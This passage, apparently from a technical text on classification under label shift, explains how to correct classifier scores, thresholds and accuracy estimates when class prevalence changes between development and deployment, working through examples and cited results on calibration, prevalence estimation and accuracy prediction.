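The corrected score is only as precise as the prevalence estimate. If prevalence is somewhere between 1% and 5%, the corrected value of the 0.90 score could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.32.

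### Expected cost and the threshold

If a missed positive and a false alarm are equally bad, the classifier should flag a case when its corrected score is above 0.50. The table shows that a corrected score of 0.50 corresponds to an original score of 0.98. The developers can therefore get the same decisions by correcting the scores and keeping the threshold at 0.50, or by keeping the original scores and raising the threshold to 0.98.

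The three score bands used earlier are too coarse for this threshold. Scores in the top band average 0.95, so a rule that treats all its cases alike would flag nothing. Finer scores can lower the error rate. Suppose 40% of positives and 0.2% of negatives score 0.98 or more. Among 10,000 deployment cases, the new threshold would find 80 of the 200 positives and raise about 20 false alarms. The error rate would be 1.4%, compared with 5.1% at the old threshold and 2% for never flagging. However, the classifier would miss 60% of the positives. The developers could also hardly verify the 0.2% figure, because it amounts to less than one of their 200 negatives.

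Most users wouldn't accept so many missed positives, because they consider a missed positive worse than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed positive has a loss of c. For a case with corrected score s, flagging has an expected loss of 1 − s and not flagging has an expected loss of c × s, so flagging is better when s is above 1/(1 + c).

| Cost of a missed positive, in false alarms | Threshold on corrected scores | Threshold on original scores |
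|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

An operator who leaves the original threshold at 0.50 is therefore treating a missed positive as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be sensible for a dangerous disease, but someone should choose it deliberately.

With a cost ratio of 9, as in the ADNEX example, the three-band classifier should still flag the top band, whose corrected score is 0.27. In 10,000 cases, flagging only that band misses 20 positives and raises 490 false alarms, which together are equivalent to 670 false alarms. Flagging nothing would be equivalent to 1,800. Flagging the middle band as well would be equivalent to about 2,030, because it would add 1,470 false alarms to find only 12 more positives.

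### More than two classes

With several classes, each class k has a weight w(k), its share in deployment divided by its share in the development data. The correction multiplies each score by its class's weight and then divides by the total, so that the scores again add up to 1:

corrected score for class k = w(k) × score(k) / Σⱼ w(j) × score(j)

Suppose a classifier for skin lesions was trained on equal numbers of melanomas, other cancers and harmless moles. In deployment, their shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, so the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1.

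| | Melanoma | Other cancer | Harmless mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Score × weight | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Corrected score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Melanoma goes from the most likely class to the least likely, but it may still be the best decision. The best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum, over the other classes, of each class's corrected score times the cost of the mistake if that class is the true one. If missing a melanoma costs 5 and every other mistake costs 1, deciding "melanoma" has the lowest expected cost, 0.24 + 0.56 = 0.80, compared with 5 × 0.20 + 0.24 = 1.24 for "harmless mole" and 5 × 0.20 + 0.56 = 1.56 for "other cancer".

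### Common mistakes

The old prevalence in the formula has to be the one the scores reflect, which often differs from the natural prevalence. Suppose that 10% of the original records were positive, and the developers resampled them to 50% for training. Entering 10% as the old prevalence would change a score of 0.90 to 0.62 instead of the correct 0.16. Class weights have the same effect as resampling, so counting each positive nine times in the training loss also turns 10% into an effective 50%.

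Even the class counts in the final training set may not match the scores. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) compared these counts with the average of the classifier's predictions on its training set. On Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, they trained on very uneven class shares and tested on equal ones. Correcting the scores with the class counts raised accuracy from 25% to 28%, while correcting them with the average predictions raised it to 33%. On two other collections, the choice made almost no difference unless they also recalibrated the scores. Recalibrating with class constants, as in the previous section, largely avoids the problem if the developers then take the old shares from the calibration data.

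Another mistake is to correct scores that were never calibrated. The overconfident classifier from the previous section gives a score of 0.99 where 0.925 would be right. At 2% prevalence, the formula turns 0.99 into 0.67, but the correct result is 0.20. An equal-cost rule would then flag cases that are four times as likely to be negative as positive. More deployment data don't solve this. *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (Jeong, An and colleagues, 2026) analyses a classifier that updates its correction as unlabelled cases arrive. It splits the error into a part that vanishes over time and a part that depends on the quality of the calibration.

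Calibration can also lower accuracy. Sipka and colleagues found that temperature scaling with class constants often did so for classifiers trained on uneven classes, perhaps because the constants fitted chance errors in the validation data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, final accuracy was 34.3% with no correction, 34.6% with correction by expectation-maximisation alone, and 27.3% with both this calibration and the correction.

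When several people handle the same classifier, they may correct for the class mix twice by mistake. An operator may correct scores that the vendor has already corrected, or apply the 0.98 threshold to corrected scores. Dividing the odds by 49 twice turns the score of 0.90 into 0.004.

The average corrected score over the deployment cases should equal the estimated prevalence, and checking this catches many of these errors. In the running example, the three bands have corrected scores of 0.001, 0.008 and 0.27, and their average, weighted by the number of deployment cases in each band, is 2%. After a double correction, the average would be 0.05%.

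The average predicted probability has to be taken over a population with the target prevalence. *Development and internal validation of VA-BLED for 1-year esophageal variceal bleeding risk* describes a model for people with cirrhosis, built on a sample in which half the patients had a bleed. It adapts the model to prevalences of 5%, 10% and 15% by shifting the constant term until the average predicted probability equals the target. This agrees with the prior-odds correction if the average is over a population with that prevalence, but would overcorrect if it were over a balanced sample. In the running example, the properly corrected scores average 13% on the balanced test set. Forcing that average down to 2% would give the flagged cases a score of 0.04 instead of 0.27.

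### The evidence from medical images

Godau and colleagues, whose measurements of shifts in accuracy and other metrics appeared earlier, ran the most extensive test of these corrections in medical imaging. Their 30 tasks each had between 1,200 and 121,583 images and two to eight classes, and ranged from X-rays and MRI to microscopy and images from swallowed cameras. For each task, they used 50% of the images for training, 10% for validation and calibration, 10% for a balanced test set, and 30% for the uneven subsets that stood in for deployment.

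They compared five treatments of the scores: no recalibration, temperature scaling with and without class weights, and temperature scaling with class constants ("affine scaling"), also with and without class weights. The scores became less accurate as the classes became more uneven, both without recalibration and with temperature scaling.

The prior-odds correction shifts the log odds by a constant, but temperature scaling only multiplies them by a positive number, so it cannot make the same correction. In the running example, a score of 0.90 has to fall to 0.16, but no temperature can lower it below 0.50. For the same reason, temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score.

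Constants alone were not enough either, because fitting them on the unweighted calibration data makes the scores match that data's class mix. Godau and colleagues therefore gave each calibration case the weight of its class. With the running example's weights of 0.04 and 1.96, the 200 positives count as 8 cases and the 200 negatives as 392. If the original scores were already calibrated, this weighted fit would find a temperature of 1 and reproduce the prior-odds correction, apart from sampling error. Otherwise, it would also repair the calibration.

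Only this weighted affine scaling kept the calibration error close to zero at every class mix. On the 24 tasks with two classes, choosing the class with the higher recalibrated score also gave the best achievable accuracy, and the expected cost, with all mistakes weighted equally, was on average 25% lower than without recalibration. The gains persisted with random errors added to the prevalences.

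Thresholds tuned on the balanced test set did not transfer to the uneven subsets. Predicting the class with the higher score also did not always give the best F1 score or Matthews coefficient, so maximising either requires searching for a separate threshold.

Accuracy did not transfer either, and recalibration raised the largest gap between the balanced test set and simulated deployment from 0.18 to 0.41. This is less strange than it sounds, because a classifier adjusted to an uneven class mix will do worse on balanced data. A rule that never flags, for instance, has an error rate of 50% on the running example's test set and 2% in deployment. The remedy is to calculate the expected cost with the deployment shares:

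expected cost = Σₖ share of class k × Σⱼ cost of calling k "j" × fraction of class k that the classifier calls "j"

With this formula, the test set gave reliable predictions of the cost in deployment.

Such corrections were rare. Godau and colleagues examined 53 works from January 2020 to early March 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters reported no decision rule, which probably means they chose the class with the highest score.

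The original study assumed that the deployment class mix was known, either exactly or with some error. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), reported that on these 30 tasks the mix can also be estimated accurately from the data. Both versions support the correction under favourable conditions. In the 2023 experiments, the deployment images came from the same collections as the training images, so label shift held by design, and the imbalance never exceeded 10 to 1. The running example's imbalance of 49 to 1 is a harder test of both the calibration and the prevalence estimate.

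Thresholds set from historical data can miss their target in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a classifier with thresholds set this way flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall at two screening services in roughly the first two weeks, above the target at both. Human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the thresholds using the new data, the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A change in class mix is unlikely to be the main cause of the high initial rates. Nearly all women who attend screening are healthy, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, and a modest change in prevalence would barely move it.

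### Recalibrating with unlabelled deployment data

Ordinary calibration compares scores with labels, which are missing in deployment. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, found a way to estimate the calibration error without them. Under label shift, the share of positives in a score band is

class weight × (share of development cases that are positive and in the band) / (share of deployment cases in the band)

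For the running example's top band, this is 0.04 × 0.45 / 0.067, or 27%. The original scores in that band average 0.95, so the calibration error there is 68 percentage points. LaSCal estimates this error for every band and class, then chooses the temperature that makes it smallest overall.

The researchers tested it on photographs, product reviews and pictures from wildlife cameras. In each case, they trained on data where some classes were more common than others and tested on data where all classes were equally common. The table gives the calibration error, summed over classes and averaged over four models (lower is better).

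| Data | No calibration | Temperature scaling on development data | Expectation-maximisation with class constants | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews (5 classes) | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife cameras (20 classes) | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal did far better than the other methods on CIFAR-100, but that result may overstate how well it works. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that it chose a much higher temperature there than the others did, and suspected that the optimisation was the cause. A very high temperature pushes every score towards 1/100. When all 100 classes are equally common, a model that gives each class a score of 1% for every image is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though its scores are uninformative.

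As already described, a single temperature is of limited use for a rare class because it cannot lower the running example's top band from 0.95 to 0.27 and does not change any decision that weights all errors equally. Developers can also use the estimate of calibration error to fit other corrections, including ones with class constants. In tests on images of lymph nodes, the estimate stayed close to the true calibration error even when the data went from five negatives per positive to four positives per negative. It needed about 4,000 cases to be accurate and tended to be too high with fewer.

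Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, took a simpler route that makes no assumption about the shape of the miscalibration:

1. Divide the scores into bins.
2. In each bin, count how often each class occurs among labelled calibration cases.
3. Multiply these frequencies by the class weights and rescale them to add up to 1.
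4. Give every deployment case in the bin the resulting probabilities.

Their example starts with two equally common classes, one of which rises to 80% in deployment. Even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated before the change, about 80% of the cases it originally scored near 0.5 now belong to that class. In simulations, binning gave badly calibrated probabilities without weights and nearly perfectly calibrated ones with them. Estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones.

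They also proved a bound on the error. Let κ be the largest class weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. The total error in a bin's corrected probabilities is then at most

2κ × (error in the bin's original frequencies) + 2 × (largest error in a weight) / (smallest nonzero weight)

In their example κ is 4, but in the running example it is 49. The top band contains 190 labelled cases, for which their formula allows an error of about 0.24 in the original frequencies. Multiplying this by 98 gives a bound of more than 20 on a quantity that cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative. The actual uncertainty is smaller but still considerable. If the specificity is between 91% and 97%, the top band's corrected score is between 0.17 and 0.38.

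Developers who don't trust the weights can use a different method from the same paper. It gives each case a set of possible classes instead of a probability. Each class has its own cut-off, chosen so that the set leaves out the true class in at most, say, 10% of that class's cases. Under label shift, this limit holds whatever the class mix, for the same reason that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But as with those measures, you can't work out from it alone how many flags are false.

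### Why a known prevalence does not settle the correction

Suppose a bank knows that 5% of its borrowers will default, up from 1% in the development data. Tasche shows that many adjustments to the borrowers' default probabilities give an average of 5%, each corresponding to a different assumption about what has changed. The overall default rate is therefore not enough to determine each borrower's new probability.

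A correction can pass the average-score check and still be wrong. In the running example, the original scores average 14.3% in deployment, so multiplying each by 0.02/0.143 brings the average to 2%, as the prior-odds correction does. But the flagged cases then get a score of 0.13 instead of 0.27, and the lowest band gets 0.007 instead of 0.001. Under label shift, only the prior-odds correction is right.

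Tasche compared eight methods on an artificial portfolio with 17 credit grades and a development AUC of 0.802. He deliberately chose a deployment distribution that no mixture of the development classes could produce, so the label shift assumption did not hold.

| Method | Main assumption | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped scaling | All probabilities change by one factor, up to a maximum of 1 | 5.0% | 0.950 | 0.132 |
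| Prior-odds correction | Label shift | 6.0% | 0.930 | 0.160 |
| Fitted odds factor | Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.932 | 0.142 |
| Platt scaling | Same AUC; new log odds are linear in the old probability | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.179 |
| Logistic matching | Same AUC; new log odds are linear in the old log odds | 5.0% | 0.803 | 0.192 |
| Normal matching | Same AUC; as above, with normal quantiles in place of log odds | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.192 |
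| ROC-based matching | Same AUC; its curve has the shape that two bell curves of equal width produce | 4.9% | 0.799 | 0.191 |
| Two-parameter matching | Same AUC; an adjustable version of the ROC-based formula | 5.0% | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The prior-odds correction misses the 5% target because its assumption fails. The fitted odds factor corrects the average by multiplying all the odds by one further constant, which has the same effect as shifting a model's constant term until the average over the deployment cases is right. But the implied AUC is then 0.932, as if the classifier had become much better at recognising defaulters. The last five methods have two adjustable constants and use the second to keep the AUC near its development value.

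The last column matters to a bank because the capital it must hold against a loan rises with the probability of default, but more and more slowly. Tasche uses the square root as a simple stand-in for this rule. Two borrowers with a default probability of 5% each have an average square root of 0.22, while one at 1% and one at 9% average 0.20. Methods that separate the borrowers more sharply therefore lead to lower capital requirements for the same number of expected defaults. Logistic matching gives a figure 45% higher than capped scaling does.

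Tasche recommends keeping the AUC fixed because it gives suitably cautious results for banks. That is reasonable when the mixture check has failed and underestimating risk is the greater danger, but unlabelled data cannot confirm that the AUC is unchanged. When label shift holds, the prior-odds correction already preserves the AUC, and both the fitted odds factor and logistic matching reduce to that correction.

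All eight methods also assume that borrowers with equal old scores should get equal new scores. If a recession hits construction harder than health care, a builder and a nurse who once had the same score no longer have the same risk, and adjusting the scores alone cannot separate them.

Some recalibration methods assume the opposite of label shift. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* presents one that handles changes in how images are taken but requires the prevalence to stay roughly the same. If the prevalence has changed to a known value, users can resample the reference data to match it. The paper advises against automatic recalibration when the cause of the shift is unclear.

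### Reweighting the scores or retraining the classifier

Developers can also use the class weights to retrain the classifier, so that each training case counts in proportion to its class's weight, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on incremental prior update. Under label shift, retraining should not be necessary for a flexible, well-calibrated classifier, because the corrected scores are already the right probabilities for the new population.

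Sipka and colleagues compared the two approaches when the new class mix was known. For retraining, they drew training images in the new class proportions, which serves much the same purpose as weighting them. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Data and change in class shares | No correction | Corrected scores | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, uneven to equal | 31.7 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
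| CIFAR-100, equal to uneven | 63.8 | 69.1 | 67.3 |
| Places365, uneven to equal | 25.1 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| ImageNet, uneven to equal | 34.3 | 37.3 | 30.0 |

Correcting the scores beat retraining every time, and when the shares went from uneven to equal, retraining did either no better than doing nothing or clearly worse. A likely reason is that the network saw the few images of the rare classes repeatedly and memorised them. Each row includes only one retraining run, so the small difference in the second row is uncertain, but the others are large. The paper also cites an earlier result by Alexandari and colleagues that expectation-maximisation on calibrated scores beat retraining with weights from black box shift estimation and its regularized variant.

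The correction also helped on two tasks with naturally uneven classes. It raised the accuracy of a classifier of 10,000 plant species from 38.0% to 41.4% on a new set of 2,072 images, whose class mix the researchers had to estimate. The gain was smaller, from 57.1% to 58.2%, for a classifier trained on pictures from the web and tested on ImageNet, where all classes are equally common.

The case for retraining is stronger when the model is too simple to describe all the data well. A short decision tree trained on balanced data places its few splits where they best separate balanced classes. Correcting the scores afterwards cannot move those splits, but retraining with weights can. Retraining with weights is also an option when the classifier gives only decisions, or when its scores cannot be calibrated well, because the confusion-matrix methods for estimating the weights do not need calibrated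 scores.

A compromise is to train the model on all the data and then fine-tune it briefly on data with the new class mix. The winners of the 2017 iNaturalist contest, in which programs identify species in photographs, did this with a balanced subset, but their success doesn't show that fine-tuning works better than correcting the scores.

In the running example, retraining with the weights of 0.04 and 1.96 would give the 200 positives only as much influence as 8 unweighted cases, and the developers would have to retrain whenever the prevalence changed. Correcting the scores takes one multiplication per case. If the features within a class have changed, neither approach is enough, and the developers need labelled cases from the new population.

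## Predicting the error rate on the deployment population

The simplest way to predict the error rate in deployment is to weight each class's error rate on the development data by that class's estimated share in deployment. For the running example, this gives the 5.1% calculated earlier. Weighting the individual test errors gives the same answer, because each of the 20 missed positives counts as 0.04 of an error and each of the 10 false alarms as 1.96, for a total of 20.4 errors in 400 cases. Garg and colleagues point out that this reweighting works for any classifier under label shift.

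The prediction must be based on the error rates of the decision rule in use. If the operators have raised the threshold to 0.98, the predicted error rate is 1.4%, as in the previous section.

### How uncertain the prediction is

The 5.1% treats the specificity of 95% as exact, but a test on 200 negatives only places it between about 91% and 97%. This matters a great deal, even if the prevalence is known to be 2% and the sensitivity 90%:

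| Specificity | Error rate | PPV | Expected flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 9.0% | 17% | 10.6% |
| 93% | 7.1% | 21% | 8.7% |
| 95% | 5.1% | 27% | 6.7% |
| 97% | 3.1% | 38% | 4.7% |

The observed flag rate narrows this range. The classifier flags 6.7% of the 10,000 deployment cases, with a sampling error of about half a percentage point. With a specificity of 91%, it would flag at least 9% of cases at any prevalence, which rules out the first row. A specificity of 93% is possible only if there are almost no positives.

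The flag rate also leads to a formula that does not contain the specificity. False alarms are the flags that remain after subtracting the true ones, or flag rate − prevalence × sensitivity. Adding the missed positives gives

error rate = flag rate − prevalence × (2 × sensitivity − 1)

In the example, this is 6.7% − 2% × 0.8 = 5.1%. If sensitivity is above 50%, the error rate cannot exceed the flag rate, so the worst case is about 7% rather than 9%. This limit does not apply at the threshold of 0.98, because sensitivity is only 40% there. The classifier would flag 1.0% of cases and misclassify 1.4%.

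How much the formula helps depends on where the prevalence comes from. The following table holds the flag rate at 6.7% and the sensitivity at 90%:

| Source of the prevalence | Prevalence | Error rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 2% | 5.1% | 27% |
| Audit of 1,000 random cases that found 20 positives | 1.3% to 3.1% | 4.2% to 5.7% | 17% to 42% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0% to 5.0% | 2.7% to 6.7% | 0% to 67% |

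In the first row, sampling error in the flag rate and the sensitivity adds an uncertainty of about ±0.5 percentage points to the error rate and about ±2 points to the PPV. The prediction no longer depends on the 200 negatives, and it would hold even if the specificity had changed since development. In the last row, the flag rate is needed to estimate the prevalence, so it cannot also be used to estimate the specificity. The error rate is still roughly known, but the PPV is practically unknown.

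A balanced test set therefore often has too few negatives to predict the error rate precisely at low prevalence. Half of its labeled cases are positive, although missed positives make up only 20 of the 510 errors in 10,000 deployment cases. If the prevalence is known, the developers would need about 1,750 negatives in the test set to predict the error rate to within one percentage point.

### Reading accuracy from the scores

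Other methods predict accuracy from the classifier's confidence, which is the score of the class it chose. For a flagged case this is the score itself, and for an unflagged case it is one minus the score. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, describe three such methods:

- Average confidence uses the mean confidence over the deployment cases as the predicted accuracy.
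- Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the accuracy on the development data and subtracts the fall in mean confidence between development and deployment.
- Average thresholded confidence (ATC) looks for a cut-off such that the share of development cases with higher confidence equals the development accuracy. The share of deployment cases above the same cut-off is the predicted accuracy.

In the running example, the classifier's confidence is about 0.95 in the lowest score band, 0.71 in the middle band and 0.95 in the top band. The methods then predict the following error rates, if the ATC cut-off removes the same fraction of the middle band in both populations:

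| Method | Predicted error rate at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.3% |
| DoC | 8.3% |
| ATC | 10.6% |
| Average confidence with corrected scores | 5.1% |

With the original scores, all three methods predict that the error rate will rise from 7.5%, but it falls to 5.1%. The middle band, where confidence is lowest, grows from 10.5% of cases to 14.8%, which lowers the mean confidence. But nearly all the cases in that band are now negatives, which the classifier correctly leaves unflagged.

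Average confidence computed from the original scores would be correct under covariate shift, because calibrated scores would stay calibrated. Under label shift, the developers first have to correct the scores to the new prevalence. They also have to average the probability that each decision actually taken is correct, which is 0.27 for a flagged case with a corrected score of 0.27. If a program instead takes the larger of the two class probabilities, 0.73 in this case, the predicted accuracy becomes 98%, which is the accuracy of a rule that never flags.

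Unlike average confidence, DoC removes a constant bias in the scores. For example, the overconfident classifier from earlier is right on 92.5% of each class, but its confidence is always 0.99. Average confidence predicts an error rate of 1%. DoC predicts 7.5%, which is correct at every class mix because both classes have the same error rate.

When Garg and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022, they found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On natural variants of ImageNet, its predictions were off by 0.8 percentage points on average after temperature scaling, compared with 5.8 for DoC. Its average error reached 18 points in one collection where the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes. But the tests mostly changed the images themselves, for example by adding blur or replacing photographs with drawings, so they provide little evidence about label shift. Adapting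 the ATC cut-off to a new class mix would require the reweighted error rate, which is already the estimate ATC would be used to produce.

### Solving for the whole confusion matrix

LEAP (linear equation-based accuracy prediction) is a 2024 method by Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani for label shift. As Moreo describes it, LEAP treats every cell of the deployment confusion matrix as an unknown, so n classes give n² unknowns. The linear equations relating these unknowns come from the label shift assumption and a separate estimate of the class mix. LEAP gets that estimate from KDEy, a distribution-matching method that uses smoothed distributions of the classifier's scores.

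A system of this kind for the running example, with each cell expressed as a share of all deployment cases, is:

- true positives + false positives + false negatives + true negatives = 1
- true positives + false positives = 0.067, the observed flag rate
- true positives + false negatives = 0.02, the estimated prevalence
- false positives = 0.05 × (false positives + true negatives), from the specificity on the test set

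The solution is 1.8% true positives, 4.9% false positives, 0.2% false negatives and 93.1% true negatives. These four numbers are enough to calculate the error rate, the PPV and every other measure based on decisions. As in the flag-rate check, an impossible solution, such as a negative share of true positives, is a sign that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

### How calibration, prevalence and accuracy are connected

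Moreo proved that, with two classes, a perfect method for calibrating scores, estimating prevalence or predicting accuracy also solves the other two problems. The main steps are simple:

- From calibration to prevalence: average the calibrated scores. Each score equals the share of positives among the cases that have it, so the average is the overall share of positives.
- From calibration to accuracy: split the cases into flagged and unflagged, and calibrate each group separately. The average score in the flagged group is the PPV, and one minus the average in the unflagged group is the NPV. Weighting the two by the sizes of the groups gives the accuracy.
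- From prevalence to calibration: take all cases with the same original score, estimate the prevalence among them, and use the result as their new score.
- From accuracy to prevalence: predict the accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Among flagged cases, accuracy is the share of positives, and among unflagged cases it is the share of negatives. In the running example, an accuracy of 26.9% on the 6.7% of cases that are flagged and 99.8% on the rest gives a prevalence of 2%.

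The two remaining links combine these. A perfect prevalence estimator can be used to calibrate the classifier, and the calibrated classifier can then be used to predict accuracy. A perfect accuracy predictor can be used to estimate prevalence, and that estimate can then be used for calibration.

Calibrating flagged and unflagged cases separately is essential. If every case in the running example received a score of 0.02, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for the whole population, and their average would equal the true prevalence. But average confidence would predict an error rate of 8.4% instead of 5.1%, because the scores would not distinguish flagged from unflagged cases.

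The proof assumes perfect methods, which are right for every group of cases, even a few cases that share a score. A good but imperfect method for one problem may not be good for the others, because its errors may cancel out over the whole population but not within each group. In Moreo's experiments on covariate shift, a calibration method called TransCal gave the best prevalence estimates but some of the worst accuracy predictions. Splitting also leaves less data for each estimate. In the running example, the flagged group contains only 10 development negatives.

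### Accuracy prediction under label shift

Moreo also tested practical versions of these conversions against methods built for each task. For label shift, he trained four kinds of classifier on each of ten datasets of 1,473 to 5,473 cases. For every combination of dataset and classifier, he drew 100 test samples of 250 cases, with a prevalence chosen at random between 0% and 100%. The table gives the average error in the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, over the ten datasets. The first column of results shows the error from assuming that the accuracy on held-out development data still applies.

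| Classifier | Development accuracy | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Naive Bayes | 10.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The fourth classifier, a small neural network, gave results similar to those for logistic regression. LEAP had the best average rank over all test samples, closely followed by DoC. LEAP also stayed accurate when the shift was large, while DoC became less accurate. The methods adapted from calibration and prevalence estimation sometimes did very well and sometimes failed badly, and none had a better average rank than LEAP, DoC or ATC.

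DoC did well here partly because Moreo prepared it for label shift. He drew samples with many different class mixes from the development data and fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the change in confidence. In the running example, accuracy rises by 2.9 points for every point that mean confidence falls, so such a regression would correctly predict an error rate of 5.1%. It would also multiply the noise in the mean confidence by 2.9, which alone gives the prediction a standard error of about 1.6 points in a sample of 250 cases.

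LEAP's worst result was an average error of 32.5 points, for naive Bayes on a yeast protein dataset. There, the share of cases the classifier flagged differed from the true prevalence by 51 points on average, about as much as if it had flagged everything or nothing. Youden's J was therefore probably close to zero, which would leave LEAP with almost no information. LEAP also needs label shift to hold. When Moreo changed the source of the texts in a test on film and business reviews, LEAP did no better than assuming that the development accuracy still applied.

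Even the better predictions, which are off by four to five percentage points on average, would be of little use for a classifier whose error rate is about 5%. Part of the prediction error comes from the small samples, so larger samples should give better predictions.

### A test on chest X-rays

Flühmann and colleagues tested confidence-based methods on three public collections of chest X-rays, each containing 112,120 to 223,228 images. They trained separate classifiers on each collection for three conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They then predicted each classifier's performance on new images from its own collection and on images from the other two.

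Extended versions of ATC and DoC predict the whole confusion matrix, because accuracy alone is not very informative when a condition is rare. The extended ATC uses one cut-off for flagged cases, chosen to reproduce the PPV in the development data, and another for unflagged cases, chosen to reproduce the NPV. The extended DoC also adjusts PPV and NPV separately. Multiplying the predicted PPV by the number of flagged cases gives the estimated number of true positives, and the remaining flagged cases are counted as false positives. Multiplying the predicted NPV by the number of unflagged cases gives the estimated number of true negatives, and the remaining unflagged cases are counted as false negatives.

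On images from a classifier's own collection, every method except average confidence predicted both accuracy and PPV to within one percentage point. On the other collections, the average errors in percentage points were much larger:

| Method | Accuracy | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 23.6 | 16.0 |
| ATC, flagged and unflagged separately | 2.8 | 14.8 | 10.5 |
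| DoC | 6.8 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| DoC, flagged and unflagged separately | 3.6 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

Separate treatment helped with both accuracy and PPV, but a prediction that is within three points for accuracy can still be off by 15 points for PPV. Average confidence was nearly as bad for PPV on the classifiers' own collections, and the researchers attribute this to poor calibration.

They next isolated the effect of the class mix. In the collection for this test, 38% of the images showed fluid around the lungs. They drew samples of 1,000 test images with prevalences between 5% and 95%, taking 50 samples at each level. ATC and DoC were accurate near 38% but got worse as the prevalence moved away from it. Average confidence was accurate only where the calibration error happened to be low. No method predicted all the measures well under prevalence shift.

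The original versions of ATC and DoC predicted sensitivity and specificity fairly well, which is easy because label shift leaves both unchanged, but they failed to track changes in PPV. The methods based on the confusion matrix got the direction of the change in PPV right, but with large errors, and they wrongly predicted that sensitivity and specificity would change.

In the running example, all flagged cases are in the top band, where the score is the same as before, so the extended DoC still predicts a PPV of 95%. It predicts an NPV of 91%. These figures imply a prevalence of 14% and a sensitivity of 44%, but the true values are 2% and 90%.

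None of these methods used an estimate of the new prevalence. Resampling by class produces label shift, so the natural solution would have been to weight each class's error rate by its estimated prevalence. Flühmann and colleagues did not test this or LEAP. They recommend monitoring the data for changes alongside any performance estimate, and suggest that methods for adapting to a new class mix could correct the calibration.

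### Estimating the calibration error without labels

Average confidence is a reliable estimate of accuracy only if the scores are well calibrated in deployment. This can be checked without deployment labels by using LaSCal's estimate of the calibration error, described in the previous section.

In the running example, the original scores differ from the correct ones by 12 percentage points on average. The accuracy predicted from average confidence is off by only 3 points, because the scores understate accuracy on unflagged cases and overstate it on flagged ones, and these errors partly cancel. Because errors can cancel in this way, the average calibration error is an upper limit on how far average confidence can be from the true accuracy. The predicted PPV is off by 68 points, because PPV depends only on flagged cases and the errors on unflagged cases can't offset the errors there.

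Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues introduced the estimator in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) and derived its variance, so developers can attach an error bar to it. They tested it under the same kind of shift used to test LaSCal, from uneven to equal class proportions. For one language model on Amazon reviews, the calibration error rose from 0.92 to 2.27 on their scale, and the estimate without labels was 2.02. Estimates were less accurate on wildlife camera pictures, where the estimate for one model was 1.38 and the true value was 1.08.

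The estimates became less accurate as the class sizes in the training data became more uneven, up to 16,000 negatives and 160 positives. The researchers found the class weights unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 development cases. In their test, 10 to 20 bins worked well, while 50 gave a larger error. A low estimate does not prove that label shift holds, because the calculation assumes it.

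### Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

One can also change the output so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit, instead of predicting the error rate of fixed decisions. The sets of possible classes from the previous section keep the error rate below the limit for each class separately. Simpler prediction sets use one cut-off for all classes and limit how often the set leaves out the true class overall. If a set contains both "positive" and "negative", a person has to decide.

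Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, developed a method for choosing the cut-off when the class mix has changed. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user sets a limit on the error rate, such as 10%, and a small probability that the method may exceed it because of an unlucky sample. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each cell of the development confusion matrix and for each predicted class's share in deployment.
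2. Solve the equations for the class weights by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. At each step, calculate the lowest and highest values that the intervals allow.
3. Use the resulting interval for each class weight to find the least favourable weights.
4. Choose the cut-off that keeps the error rate below the limit even with those weights.

Taking the extremes at every step makes the intervals wide. If we start with ordinary 95% intervals in the running example, the upper limit for prevalence is about 6.4%, compared with 5.0% from the interval for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The real method has to start with even wider intervals, because all of them must hold at once.

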